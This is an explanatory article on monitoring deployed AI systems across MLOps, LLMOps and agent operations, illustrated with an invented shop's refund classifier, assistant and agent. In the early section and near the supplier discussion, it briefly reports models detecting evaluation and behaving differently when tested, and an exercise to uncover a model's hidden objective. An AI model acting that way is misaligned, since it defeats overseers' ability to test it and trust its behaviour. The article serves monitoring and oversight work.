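# Validating AI systems after deployment: from MLOps to agent operations

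## What MLOps, LLMOps and agent operations each check

Validating a deployed AI system means gathering evidence that it does its intended job in real use. Most of that evidence comes from monitoring, which is any repeated measurement of a system in use, such as counting errors, grading a sample of answers, or comparing this month's inputs with last month's. This work falls under three sets of practices. MLOps (machine-learning operations) covers deploying, monitoring and updating machine-learning models, mostly ones that make predictions. LLMOps covers the same tasks for applications built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. AgentOps (agent operations) covers systems in which a language model plans, uses tools and acts.

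An invented online shop's refund service can illustrate the differences. The first version is a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes. It takes in the facts of a refund claim (the amount, the customer's past claims, the days since delivery) and flags claims that look fraudulent for a member of staff to examine. Every claim is either fraudulent or honest, though the shop may learn which only weeks later. A correct answer like this, which can be used to score an output, is called a label.

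The second version is an assistant. A language model writes answers to customers' questions about refunds, using the shop's policy documents, and has no access to money. The third version is an agent, which looks up the order, checks it against the policy, issues the refund and writes to the customer. The model runs within a harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools and memory and keeps calling the model until the task ends. A run is everything the agent does on one request. The trace is the ordered record of the run's model calls, tool calls, results and messages. The end state is what is true in the outside systems after the run, for instance whether money has left the shop's account and for which order.

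### Why tests before release are not enough

The shop would test each version before customers used it, but such tests mostly run in controlled settings. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that models sometimes fall short in real use even after very thorough testing. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently when tested.

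The simplest reason is that inputs change. The classifier's test set is a sample of old claims, so it can't contain new kinds of fraud that appear later in production traffic, the real requests a deployed system receives. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct answers. If the shop starts selling furniture, claims get larger, and the inputs have drifted. If fraudsters learn that small claims attract no attention, a small claim is no longer good evidence of honesty. The relationship between inputs and correct answers has then drifted, although the claims may look much the same as before.

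Language models add a difficulty because the same request can produce different answers. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. At this setting, a model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). The company got 80 different completions. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 gave it as New York City.

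The outputs vary because the server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. A different batch size can change the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Because computers round as they add, a new order gives slightly different sums, which occasionally changes the choice of token. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 completions were identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Whoever runs the server can therefore remove this variation, but a shop that rents its model from a provider usually cannot. Many applications also add variation on purpose by setting the temperature above zero. When the assistant passes a test case once, the shop has therefore seen only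 one of the answers it might give.

The system around the model also needs checking. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues wrote from experience at Google that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest "glue" that moves data in and out. They summed up the consequence as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", because a model mixes its inputs and a shift in one alters the weight of the others. In one of their examples, a company replaces its product numbers but keeps both the old and new ones as inputs. The model still relies on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the predictions go wrong although nobody has touched the model. Even correcting a faulty input can do harm, because a model trained on it has adapted to the fault.

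If an application rents its language model, the model can change too. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token back, and tracked the probabilities that the model gave to the candidates for that token. These probabilities vary even when nothing has been changed, for the reason Thinking Machines found, so the team flagged a change only when the shift was far outside an endpoint's normal range. They counted 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, none of them among OpenAI's 19. The team got no confirmation, as two providers declined to give details and two others did not reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software, though either might alter what the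 shop's customers read. The check costs about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but it needs an endpoint that returns probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through the gateway OpenRouter did.

The harness can also change. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which people used a version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, with a modified system prompt (the standing instructions a harness gives to a model). xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

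### From DevOps to AgentOps

Checks on running software predate MLOps, LLMOps and agent operations. Companies used to have one group write a service and another keep it running. Google's *Introduction* to its book on site reliability engineering describes the conflict this caused. Developers wanted to launch features, operators wanted nothing to break, and most outages followed a change of some kind. DevOps, which was gaining support in the software field by 2008, merged the two jobs. Google had begun developing its own approach, site reliability engineering, in 2003, when it put a software engineer in charge of a production team of seven.

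Site reliability engineering replaced the goal of zero outages with an error budget, which is one minus the availability target. A service with a target of 99.99% may be down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year, and developers may use that allowance for risky launches. Google traced roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, so site reliability engineers release changes in stages, detect problems quickly and roll back. The later disciplines adopted all three practices.

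Those habits suit failures that are easy to notice, such as a page that will not load or a server that returns an error. The refund classifier can answer every request on time, without an error, and still let through twice as much fraud as it did a year ago. To catch predictions that are prompt and well formed but wrong, MLOps added data pipelines, retraining and drift to what operators monitor.

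With language models, the output became prose, which can be fluent, polite and wrong, and often has no single correct version to compare it with. Engineers also change different things. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), they often change a prompt, a collection of documents the model searches, or the plan by which several agents pass work to one another. Editing one sentence of the assistant's prompt can alter thousands of answers without any retraining.

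Agents introduced failures caused by the order of actions or their consequences. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, give the example of a medical scheduling agent whose user wants to keep an appointment until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call returns a success code, so a conventional log shows no error. In their other example, an expenses agent classes a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, again with every step completing normally. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (2026) attributes the trouble to the older pipelines' assumptions of bounded behaviour, fixed evaluation criteria and clear deployment checkpoints.

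The terms are much less settled than this history implies. For MLOps, *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024) found eight types of definition, with 34 studies treating it as "continuous ML" and 32 as "DevOps for ML". Stanford HAI's *What are LLMOps?* defines LLMOps broadly, as managing the whole lifecycle of applications that use language models. According to TechTarget's *large language model operations (LLMOps)*, the term spread from early 2023. Tool vendors helped spread it. For example, Weights & Biases' *Understanding LLMOps* introduced it as "yet another new term".

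AgentOps is defined even more loosely. IBM sells agent products, but its page *What is AgentOps?* calls the practices "roughly-defined" and says there is no agreed way to carry them out. It also mentions a tool named AgentOps. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) says that AgentOps extends MLOps and LLMOps without replacing them, and that it is not yet as mature or standardised as they are. *The CASE Framework* (2026) is more critical, arguing that the field accumulates practices without explaining why they work or where they will fail. AgentOps is also distinct from AIOps, which uses machine learning to run ordinary IT systems, and AgenticOps, which uses agents for the same purpose.

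The labels overlap (coordination among agents counts as LLMOps in one of these papers and as AgentOps in another), so it is safer to distinguish the disciplines by what each one checks.

| Discipline | Object checked | Usual signals | Typical failure caught | Typical failure missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevOps and site reliability engineering | The running service | Availability, response time, error codes | The refund page goes down after an update | The page works and shows a wrong decision |
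| MLOps | A predictive model and its data | Input statistics, scores, accuracy once labels arrive | The share of flagged claims jumps because one input has gone blank | A new fraud that resembles honest claims, until the labels come in |
| LLMOps | A language-model application: model, prompts, documents | Grades on sampled answers, user feedback, cost | The assistant quotes an old refund deadline after a prompt edit | A fluent wrong answer that the grader also accepts |
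| AgentOps | A whole run and its end state | Traces, tool results, state of outside systems | The agent repeats one order lookup without end | A refund on the wrong order, with a success code at every step |

An agent needs all four rows. It still runs on servers, may still call the fraud classifier, and still writes to customers.

### The four stages of AgentOps

Wang and colleagues divide AgentOps into monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause localisation and resolution. Ordinary operations follow the same order, but what happens at each stage differs.

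Monitoring an agent requires more than the usual metrics and logs. The trace should also record the inputs and outputs of each step, because a model generates many of them anew each time, and periodic checkpoints should save the agent's memory and the state of its environment. Anomaly detection is meant to identify runs that are going wrong. A fixed threshold will catch a slow server, but catching an unjustified refund requires interpreting what the agent did, often with a second language model as judge. Root cause localisation is the search for the step that caused the failure, rather than for the faulty machine or service as in traditional operations. Resolution repairs the damage, typically by returning to a sound checkpoint, adding feedback and rerunning the later steps.

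In the worked example, one agent checks a refund against the policy and passes its verdict to a second agent, which calls the payment system. After a format change, the policy agent supplies a field named "reason" where the payment system requires a "refund reason code". The payment call fails, so the error appears at the second agent although the first caused it. An operator who repaired only the failing call would see the same error on the next refund.

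*A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the survey, formally defines the faulty step. Write a run as σ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₜ, sₜ), where each *a* is an action and each *s* is a state. Let f(σ) equal 1 if the run completes its task and 0 if it does not, and let g(σ, i) be the run with action *i* corrected. Step *i* is anomalous if f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1. The survey calls this definition too narrow because it ignores vague instructions before the run and wrong answers mistaken for successes after it. The definition can also identify several steps in one run, if correcting any one of them would have made the run succeed.

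To see what the stages contribute, Wang and colleagues ran 32 small office tasks three times each. In 72 of the 96 runs, they planted a bad decision, such as choosing the wrong order or skipping the policy check. They scored whether the final result was correct and, separately, whether the agent avoided unsafe operations on the way.

| Setting | Correct result | Safe conduct | Both | Mean tool steps |
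|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 8.00 |
| Repair after the run | 99.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 16.11 |
| With anomaly detection during the run | 97.9% | 87.5% | 85.4% | 12.48 |
| With root cause localisation as well | 100.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 11.24 |

Repair after the run fixed nearly every result but did not improve safety, because correcting the final order does not undo a change already made to someone else's order. Interrupting the run did improve safety, and the remaining failures were harmful actions that had become irreversible before the next checkpoint. Localisation rescued two more runs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.50). All four settings included monitoring, so the experiment does not measure its separate effect. The detector caught all 72 faults and raised no false alarms on the 24 clean runs, but the faults were planted, so this is weak evidence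 of how it would perform on the shop's own traffic.

### What NIST found

The broadest study of monitoring practice so far is AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues that NIST, the US standards agency, published in March 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with over 250 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society, and reviewed 87 papers. The report sorts this material into six categories of monitoring, which the right-hand column applies to the refund agent.

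| Category | Question | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Share of refunds that follow the policy |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Failed order lookups, response times |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Whether customers understand a refusal |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Attempts to talk the agent into paying |
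| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and directives? | Adherence to consumer and privacy rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether refusals fall more heavily on some groups |

The Ops disciplines focus mostly on the first two rows. Rao and colleagues say that DevOps and MLOps tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems require, and they mention LLMOps and AgentOps only in a footnote, as concepts that firms have proposed. Their main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terms are all "nascent". Some of the gaps are in areas that the Ops disciplines already cover. Labels can be late, expensive or missing, drift is hard to detect, and a single system's logs are scattered across many machines.

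This evidence covers what practitioners find difficult, not how well any method works. The team took notes at the workshops rather than recording them, and stopped searching for papers in June 2025, before either version of the AgentOps survey came out. Newer tools may have solved some of these difficulties, but probably not the ones two participants raised: one found it "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and the other asked what the plan is once an anomaly turns up.

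## Deciding what to measure and what to record

Nobody can yet check the shop's aim that "refunds are handled correctly", because the shop hasn't settled which refunds count, what makes one correct, or how many mistakes it will tolerate. A checkable requirement has six parts. The indicator is a number the shop can calculate from its records, and the population is the set of cases the number covers. The baseline is the indicator's value when the work was going acceptably. The threshold is the value at which someone must act, the owner is the person who must act, and the action is what that person does.

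Rao and colleagues list baselines and thresholds among the gaps in current practice. One participant in NIST's workshops asked whether anyone had established baselines, and participants also wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. The shop can't just copy another company's measures, because the right ones depend heavily on the use. The table gives one requirement for each version of the refund service, with invented figures.

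| | Classifier | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of fraudulent claims that it flagged | Share of answers that agree with the refund policy | Share of requests that ended wrongly |
| Population | All claims made in a month, counted 90 days later | All answers about refunds in a week, estimated from a random 300 | All refund requests closed in a month, including refusals, estimated from 400 |
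| Baseline | 80%, from the first six months | 97%, from the first two months | 2%, the staff's own error rate before launch |
| Threshold | Below 70% | Below 94% | Above 4%, or a single double payment |
| Owner | Head of fraud | Head of customer support | Head of payments |
| Action | Send more claims to staff, then look for the cause | Restore the previous prompt and documents | Require staff approval for every refund |

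The classifier's indicator depends on labels, so it describes the service as it was three months ago. It also needs labels for claims that the classifier let through. If staff examined only flagged claims, they would rarely find the frauds the classifier missed, and the indicator would make it look far better than it is. Staff therefore also have to examine a random share of the unflagged claims.

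The assistant's threshold has to allow for chance. If 97% of answers are right, a weekly sample of 300 will contain nine wrong ones on average, but some weeks will have several more. A threshold of 96% would raise a false alarm about one week in eight. A threshold of 94% would do so less than once in 400 weeks, but if quality really fell to 94%, it would fail to trigger an alarm in more than half of weeks. A larger sample would reduce both false alarms and missed declines. Judge models, language models that grade another system's outputs, make larger samples practical but add errors of their own.

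For the agent, "ended wrongly" has to refer to the end state because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a task can be completed and still fail. The reviewer therefore compares the payment and order records with the policy rather than relying on the agent's message that the refund is on its way. The population includes refusals because an agent that refused everybody would never pay a wrong refund. Double payments have a separate trigger because software can check for them after every run, and a single one means a safeguard has failed.

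### Indicators that mislead

Participants in the NIST workshops named the streetlight effect, the habit of searching wherever data is easiest to get, as a major difficulty. Some numbers are easy to collect from language-model applications. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, for example, demonstrates charts of how long each model call took and how many tokens it used. These help with managing speed and cost, but they don't measure whether an agent paid the right customer. Customer ratings are easy to collect too, but one participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, so a fall in ratings may reflect a change in who answers. Before adopting an indicator, the shop can pick a failure it cares about and work out whether the indicator would change if that failure occurred.

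The participants also named Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its meaning once people are under pressure to improve it. Suppose the shop gives its support team a target for reducing the share of conversations that the assistant passes to staff. The team edits the prompt so that the assistant offers a human less readily. The share falls, but some customers with valid claims give up. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a team that tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the best score may pick a prompt whose score overstates how well it serves customers.

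The requirement for the classifier has the same weakness, since a classifier that flagged every claim would score 100%. A second indicator, such as the share of honest claims flagged, would then get worse. Staff can also review a random sample on broader criteria, without setting a target for the results. Neither defence is complete, because people can also learn to satisfy two indicators.

### What to log

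An indicator can show that something has gone wrong, but finding the cause takes more fields than calculating the indicator. In *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, a practitioner's guide to monitoring agents, Fngi (2026) advises deciding which question to answer before designing the fields. The table follows that order for the refund service. An agent needs the fields for replies as well as the fields for agents, because each of its model calls produces a reply.

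| Record | Field | Later question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Claim number and time | Which prediction does this late label belong to? |
| Prediction | Input values exactly as the model received them | Did the inputs drift, or did one go blank? |
| Prediction | Versions of the model and of the code that prepares its inputs | Did the errors begin with a release? |
| Prediction | Score, and the cut-off for flagging at the time | Would a different cut-off have caught this fraud? |
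| Prediction | Whether staff examined the claim, and why | Is it honest, or did nobody look? |
| Reply | Model requested and model that answered | Did the supplier switch models? |
| Reply | Prompt version and settings such as temperature | Did an edit cause the change? |
| Reply | Search query, with the identity and version of each document retrieved | Did the model lack the right policy, or misread it? |
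| Reply | Full question and answer | What exactly did the customer read? |
| Reply | Reason for stopping, and token counts | Did a length limit cut the answer off, and what did it cost? |
| Agent run | Versions of the harness and the tools, with the tools' descriptions | What could the agent do, and what did its instructions say about each tool? |
| Agent run | Arguments and result of every tool call, in order | Which step went wrong first? |
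| Agent run | Approvals, and who gave them | Did a person accept this refund? |
| Agent run | End state, read from the payment and order systems | Did the right customer get the right amount, once? |
| Any sampled record | Probability of selection | How many unrecorded cases does this one represent? |

The shop can reconstruct some information later. If it keeps every version of a prompt's text, it only needs to record the version number, and it can calculate past costs from token counts and an old price list. Other information is lost unless somebody records it at the time. Suppose the classifier's input in March included a customer's two past claims, and by June the customer database shows five. Anyone who recalculates the March input from the June database will include claims made after the prediction. Similarly, if the shop edits its refund policy in place, a retrieved document's ID will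 lead to the new wording, not the wording the assistant used.

Running the request again won't reliably recover a lost answer, because the model may give a different one or the supplier may have retired it. The end state is especially easy to lose, because whoever next corrects an order may overwrite the evidence that the agent got it wrong. There would also be no baseline to compare the agent with if nobody had measured the staff's error rate before the agent took over their work.

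### Spans, traces and the OpenTelemetry conventions

Monitoring tools usually store a trace as a set of spans. A span is the record of one operation, with a name, a start and end time, a status and further fields known as attributes. It also holds the identity of the span that triggered it, so the spans of a run form a tree. A refund might produce this one:

```
invoke_agent refund-agent        9.4 s
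├── chat                         1.8 s
├── execute_tool find_order      0.3 s
├── retrieval refund-policy      0.4 s
├── chat                         2.6 s
├── execute_tool issue_refund    0.9 s
└── chat                         2.1 s
```

The operation names come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software produces as it runs. Its semantic conventions define the names and meanings of fields, so one company's tool can interpret records from another's. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, the project formed a group for generative AI in April 2024. The group started with calls to models and later added agents, tool calls and the results of quality evaluations.

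The conventions are in use but unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they had the status "Development" and no official release as of 21 August. Fngi still described them as unstable in October. If an update renames a field, a dashboard that filters on the old name can silently omit part of the traffic, including any errors in it. Fngi recommends converting field names to a fixed set on export and checking regularly that dashboards cover the expected share of traffic.

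The conventions also leave much out of a trace by default. In the version before the move, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the operation type and provider name. It calls for the agent's version, the conversation ID and the requested model when available, and recommends recording the model that actually answered. Messages, standing instructions and tool descriptions are opt-in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also makes retrieved documents, tool arguments and tool results opt-in.

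With only the default fields, the trace above would show that the agent called `issue_refund` and that the call took 0.9 seconds, but not which order it refunded or how much it paid. Turning on the optional fields would record those details. The agent span still has no standard field for the prompt version or the end state, so the shop would have to add its own fields for them.

Spans also appear only where somebody has written code to produce them. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes the work each new framework requires: finding places to attach the code, matching operations to the conventions, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework changes. This takes engineers a lot of time, so OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the plan and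 the code.

### Which runs to record and which to review

The shop has to decide how much of its traffic to record, and then how many of the recorded runs people or judge models should examine. Versions, order numbers, amounts and end states are small enough to record for every run. Recording them for only a sample can miss rare failures. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests a month and one fault spoils five of them. A random 5% sample has a 77% chance of containing none of the five (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). When a customer disputes a refund, the shop also needs the record of that specific run, which a sample may not include.

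Full conversations take more space and more time to review, so it makes more sense to sample them. A random sample gives every request the same chance of selection, so its error rate directly estimates the rate across all requests. But if only 500 of the 10,000 requests involve more than £200, a random sample of 400 will include about 20 of them, too few to learn much about the most expensive mistakes. A risk-weighted sample selects these high-value requests more often.

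Suppose staff review 200 of the 500 large requests and 200 of the 9,500 small ones. They find 20 errors among the large requests and 4 among the small. The raw error rate is 24 out of 400, or 6%, which is above the agent's threshold of 4%. That figure is misleading because large requests make up half the sample but only a twentieth of the traffic. To undo the weighting, the shop divides each result by the case's probability of selection:

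estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ)

Here N is the number of requests in the population, yᵢ is 1 if reviewed request *i* ended wrongly and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that the shop selected that request. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Each large request had a 200/500 probability of selection, so it represents 2.5 requests. Each small one represents 47.5. The estimate is (20 × 2.5 + 4 × 47.5) / 10,000, or 2.4%, so the head of payments has no reason to act.

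Reviewing more of the large requests makes the estimate for them more precise but the overall estimate less precise. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from the truth, is about 1.6 percentage points for large requests, compared with 6.6 for a random sample of 400. For the overall rate, it is 0.9 points instead of 0.75, because the shop reviewed fewer small requests and each one counts for more. Risk weighting is therefore a good choice if large mistakes matter most to the shop, but random sampling is better if it mainly wants the overall rate.

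The correction works only if every request had some chance of being selected and the shop recorded that chance. If the shop reviews only runs that returned an error code, it cannot use any weighting to estimate how many runs went wrong while returning only success codes.

Software often decides at the start of a run whether to keep its trace, and OpenTelemetry recommends supplying the operation, provider and requested model at that point so that the decision can use them. But the size of the refund may not be known until several steps later. To keep more of the traces that involve large refunds, the shop has to hold each trace until the run ends and then decide.

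### Privacy, retention and cost

Customers' messages contain names, addresses and sometimes the reason they need the money back. By default, OpenTelemetry does not record instructions, inputs or outputs, because they are often sensitive and bulky. Developers can choose to record them on the spans, but OpenTelemetry considers this best suited to settings such as testing before release. For production systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and recording only a reference on the span. The team can then let many engineers see timings and errors while restricting access to conversations to a few.

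What a supplier records can vary even within one product range. Anthropic can send a business customer full traces from Claude's add-ins for Excel, Word and other office programs, including the text of prompts and the inputs and outputs of tools. Records from Cowork, another Anthropic product, contain only metadata for sessions that begin on the web or a phone. Even when content capture is off, Cowork's records include users' email addresses and error messages that may repeat part of a request, so a log without conversations is not necessarily anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could identify a user even when the recorded identifier reveals nothing.

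Stricter limits on access protect customers but slow down diagnosis, as Anthropic found in one of its own investigations in 2025. Summaries across thousands of conversations expose less about each person, but the shop can't use them to find out why one customer received two refunds. The shop can avoid part of this conflict by running a check before it deletes the data. Software could compare the account that received the money with the one that paid for the order, store "match" or "no match", and discard the account numbers. This works only for questions the shop thought of in advance.

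The shop has to keep records long enough to answer the question that takes longest. The classifier's labels take up to 90 days to arrive, so if the shop deletes inputs after 30 days, it can still count the missed frauds but can't find out what they had in common. One reasonable arrangement is to keep conversations for a few weeks, structured fields for a year, and disputed runs until the dispute ends.

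Storage costs can rise faster than the length of a run because the model usually receives the whole history again at each call. If each of 20 calls adds one message and the log saves the full history every time, it holds 210 messages (20 × 21 / 2) instead of 20. Storing each message once and referring back to it avoids the repetition. Human review is often the larger expense. At five minutes each, the agent's 400 monthly reviews take about 33 hours. Participants in the NIST workshops said that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and they singled out long agent tasks as a strain on resources.

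### Records and models that belong to suppliers

The refund agent might run on one company's platform, call a second company's model and pay through a third. Each company logs its own part. A gateway, which is software that relays requests to models, records only the traffic that passes through it, so it misses any planning or tool use inside the shop's own application. Rao and colleagues note that model developers, in turn, don't know how people use their models unless deployers collect that information and share it.

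To join the logs, the shop needs an identifier that every system records, such as its own request number attached to the payment. Without one, it has to match records by time and amount, which fails when two customers receive £20 in the same minute.

Suppliers have begun to make their records easier to obtain. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that in October Anthropic added a public beta that lets developers send traces from its models and managed agents to their own monitoring tools. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a more limited method. The customer requests one session at a time by its identifier, and would struggle to do so without having kept the identifiers. Such exports may also be off by default, as tracing is in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A deployer who turns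 on a feature like this only after an incident will have no trace of that incident.

The shop cannot see inside the supplier's model through any export. Traces can show what the agent did but not the model's hidden reasoning, and the shop has no access to the weights or training data. That access can matter. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to detect a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

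OpenTelemetry warns that even the supplier's name in a trace may be wrong, because several companies offer models through the same interface as OpenAI. The model behind a name can also change, so the shop can probe it regularly, as Chauvin's team did, and try to get a contract that requires advance notice of changes.

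## Monitoring predictive models when the right answers arrive late

The refund classifier scores a claim immediately, but the shop may wait up to 90 days for the label. If a new kind of fraud appears on 1 March, the shop has to wait until the end of June to work out what share of March's fraud the classifier caught. By then, it may have been paying the same fraudsters for four months.

Using only the labels that arrive early gives a biased answer, because clumsy frauds tend to come to light first and a claim looks honest until someone disputes it. The shop can do better by comparing months at the same age, for example by counting the frauds from February and from March that it knew about 30 days after each month ended. This comparison still misleads if banks start reporting fraud faster or slower.

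Some labels never arrive. Suppose the shop now lets the classifier refuse the most suspicious claims without a human check. A refused fraudster usually goes away, but so do some honest customers, and the shop's records look the same in both cases. As with unflagged claims, the most direct remedy is to have staff investigate a small random share of the claims that the classifier would have refused. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes a related problem in medicine. Doctors act on a model's warning to prevent the harm it predicts, so a correct warning followed by successful treatment can look like a false alarm in the labels that evaluators later use.

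### Three kinds of shift

While the shop waits for the right answers, it has the inputs and the classifier's scores. How much they reveal depends on what has changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of shift, which the table applies to refunds.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example | Visible from inputs alone? |
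|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The chance of fraud for any given input | The shop starts selling furniture, so claims get larger | Yes |
| Label shift | The overall share of fraud | What frauds look like, and what honest claims look like | Fraud doubles after Christmas, using the same old tricks | Often, but it can resemble covariate shift |
| Concept drift | The chance of fraud for a given input | The mix of inputs | Fraudsters copy ordinary small claims | No |

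Label shift often changes the share of claims flagged. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of frauds and 5% of honest claims. When 2% of claims are fraudulent, it flags 6.5% of all claims (0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 5%). When fraud doubles to 4%, it flags 8%. The classifier's operator can reverse this calculation to estimate the new share of fraud without new labels ((8 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 4%). Black box shift estimation, which Dolin and colleagues suggest for measuring the size of a label shift, uses this idea.

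The estimate assumes that the classifier still catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims. If fraud doubles and fraudsters learn to evade the classifier, so that it catches only 40% of them, it flags 6.4% of claims. The same calculation then gives a fraud rate of 1.9%, and the shop would conclude that nothing had changed. Real shifts often mix the three kinds like this. To test for concept drift, Dolin and colleagues compare the joint distribution of inputs and labels before and after deployment, which requires new labels.

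### Measuring a change in the inputs

The population stability index (PSI) is a common measure of input drift. The shop divides an input into bands and compares each band's share of claims now with its share in the baseline period:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is band *i*'s share in the baseline and aᵢ is its share now. Suppose 50% of claims used to be under £50, 30% were between £50 and £200, and 20% were larger. The shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%.

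| Band | Baseline | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under £50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 × ln(0.60) = 0.102 |
| £50 to £200 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Over £200 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 × ln(2) = 0.139 |
| Total | | | 0.24 |

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as little change and one above 0.25 as a large change, so this shift falls just short of large. The rule doesn't account for sample size. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m), where B is the number of bands and n and m are the numbers of claims in the two periods. With ten bands, that is 0.18 for 100 claims in each period and 0.002 for 10,000. PSI also depends on where the shop draws the bands, and it can't be calculated if a band is empty.

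The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test accounts for sample size and doesn't require bands. For every possible amount, it compares the shares of old and new claims at or below that amount. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. In the example, 50% of old claims and 30% of new ones are under £50, so D is at least 0.20.

The shop then checks whether chance could easily produce such a gap. At the usual 5% significance level, the threshold is about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of claims in the two periods. With 50 claims in each period, the threshold is 0.27, so a gap of 0.20 could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each, it is 0.06, and the same gap is clear evidence of a shift. With 100,000 in each, even a gap of less than one percentage point can exceed the threshold, though it may be too small to matter. Dolin and colleagues consider the test best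 for moderate sample sizes, and recommend the Anderson–Darling test when rare, extreme values matter most. Both tests assume that cases are independent, which is not true when a gang files 200 near-identical claims.

Neither PSI nor the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures whether predictions have got worse. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 4% of small claims, 2% of medium ones and 1% of large ones.

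| Situation | Shares of small, medium and large claims | Error rates in those bands | PSI | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50%, 30%, 20% | 4%, 2%, 1% | – | 2.8% |
| Customers buy dearer goods | 30%, 30%, 40% | 4%, 2%, 1% | 0.24 | 2.2% |
| Fraudsters copy small honest claims | 50%, 30%, 20% | 10%, 2%, 1% | 0 | 5.8% |

In the second row, the inputs shift a lot, but the classifier makes fewer mistakes because it gets more of the claims it handles well. In the third row, its error rate doubles while the PSI stays at zero. If the classifier had been worst on large claims, the shift in the second row would have raised the error rate.

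### False alarms from many tests

The shop could test each of the classifier's inputs for changes every week, but there may be dozens of them. If it runs 40 independent tests at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it will get two false alarms a week on average, and at least one in 87% of weeks (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Testing each type of customer separately can reveal problems that an average hides, but it also multiplies the false alarms, and staff who keep finding nothing wrong will probably stop investigating.

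The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each test uses a level of 0.125%. The chance of any false alarm in a week is then at most 5%, but real shifts have to be larger to be detected. With 1,000 claims in each period, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold rises from 0.061 to 0.086.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. The shop ranks its p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank *k* at which the p-value is no more than *k* × 0.05 / 40, and raises an alarm for every test up to that rank. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.002 and 0.003, and all the others exceed 0.05. The limits for the first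 three ranks are 0.00125, 0.0025 and 0.00375, so the shop raises alarms for all three tests, whereas under Bonferroni it would raise one only for the first.

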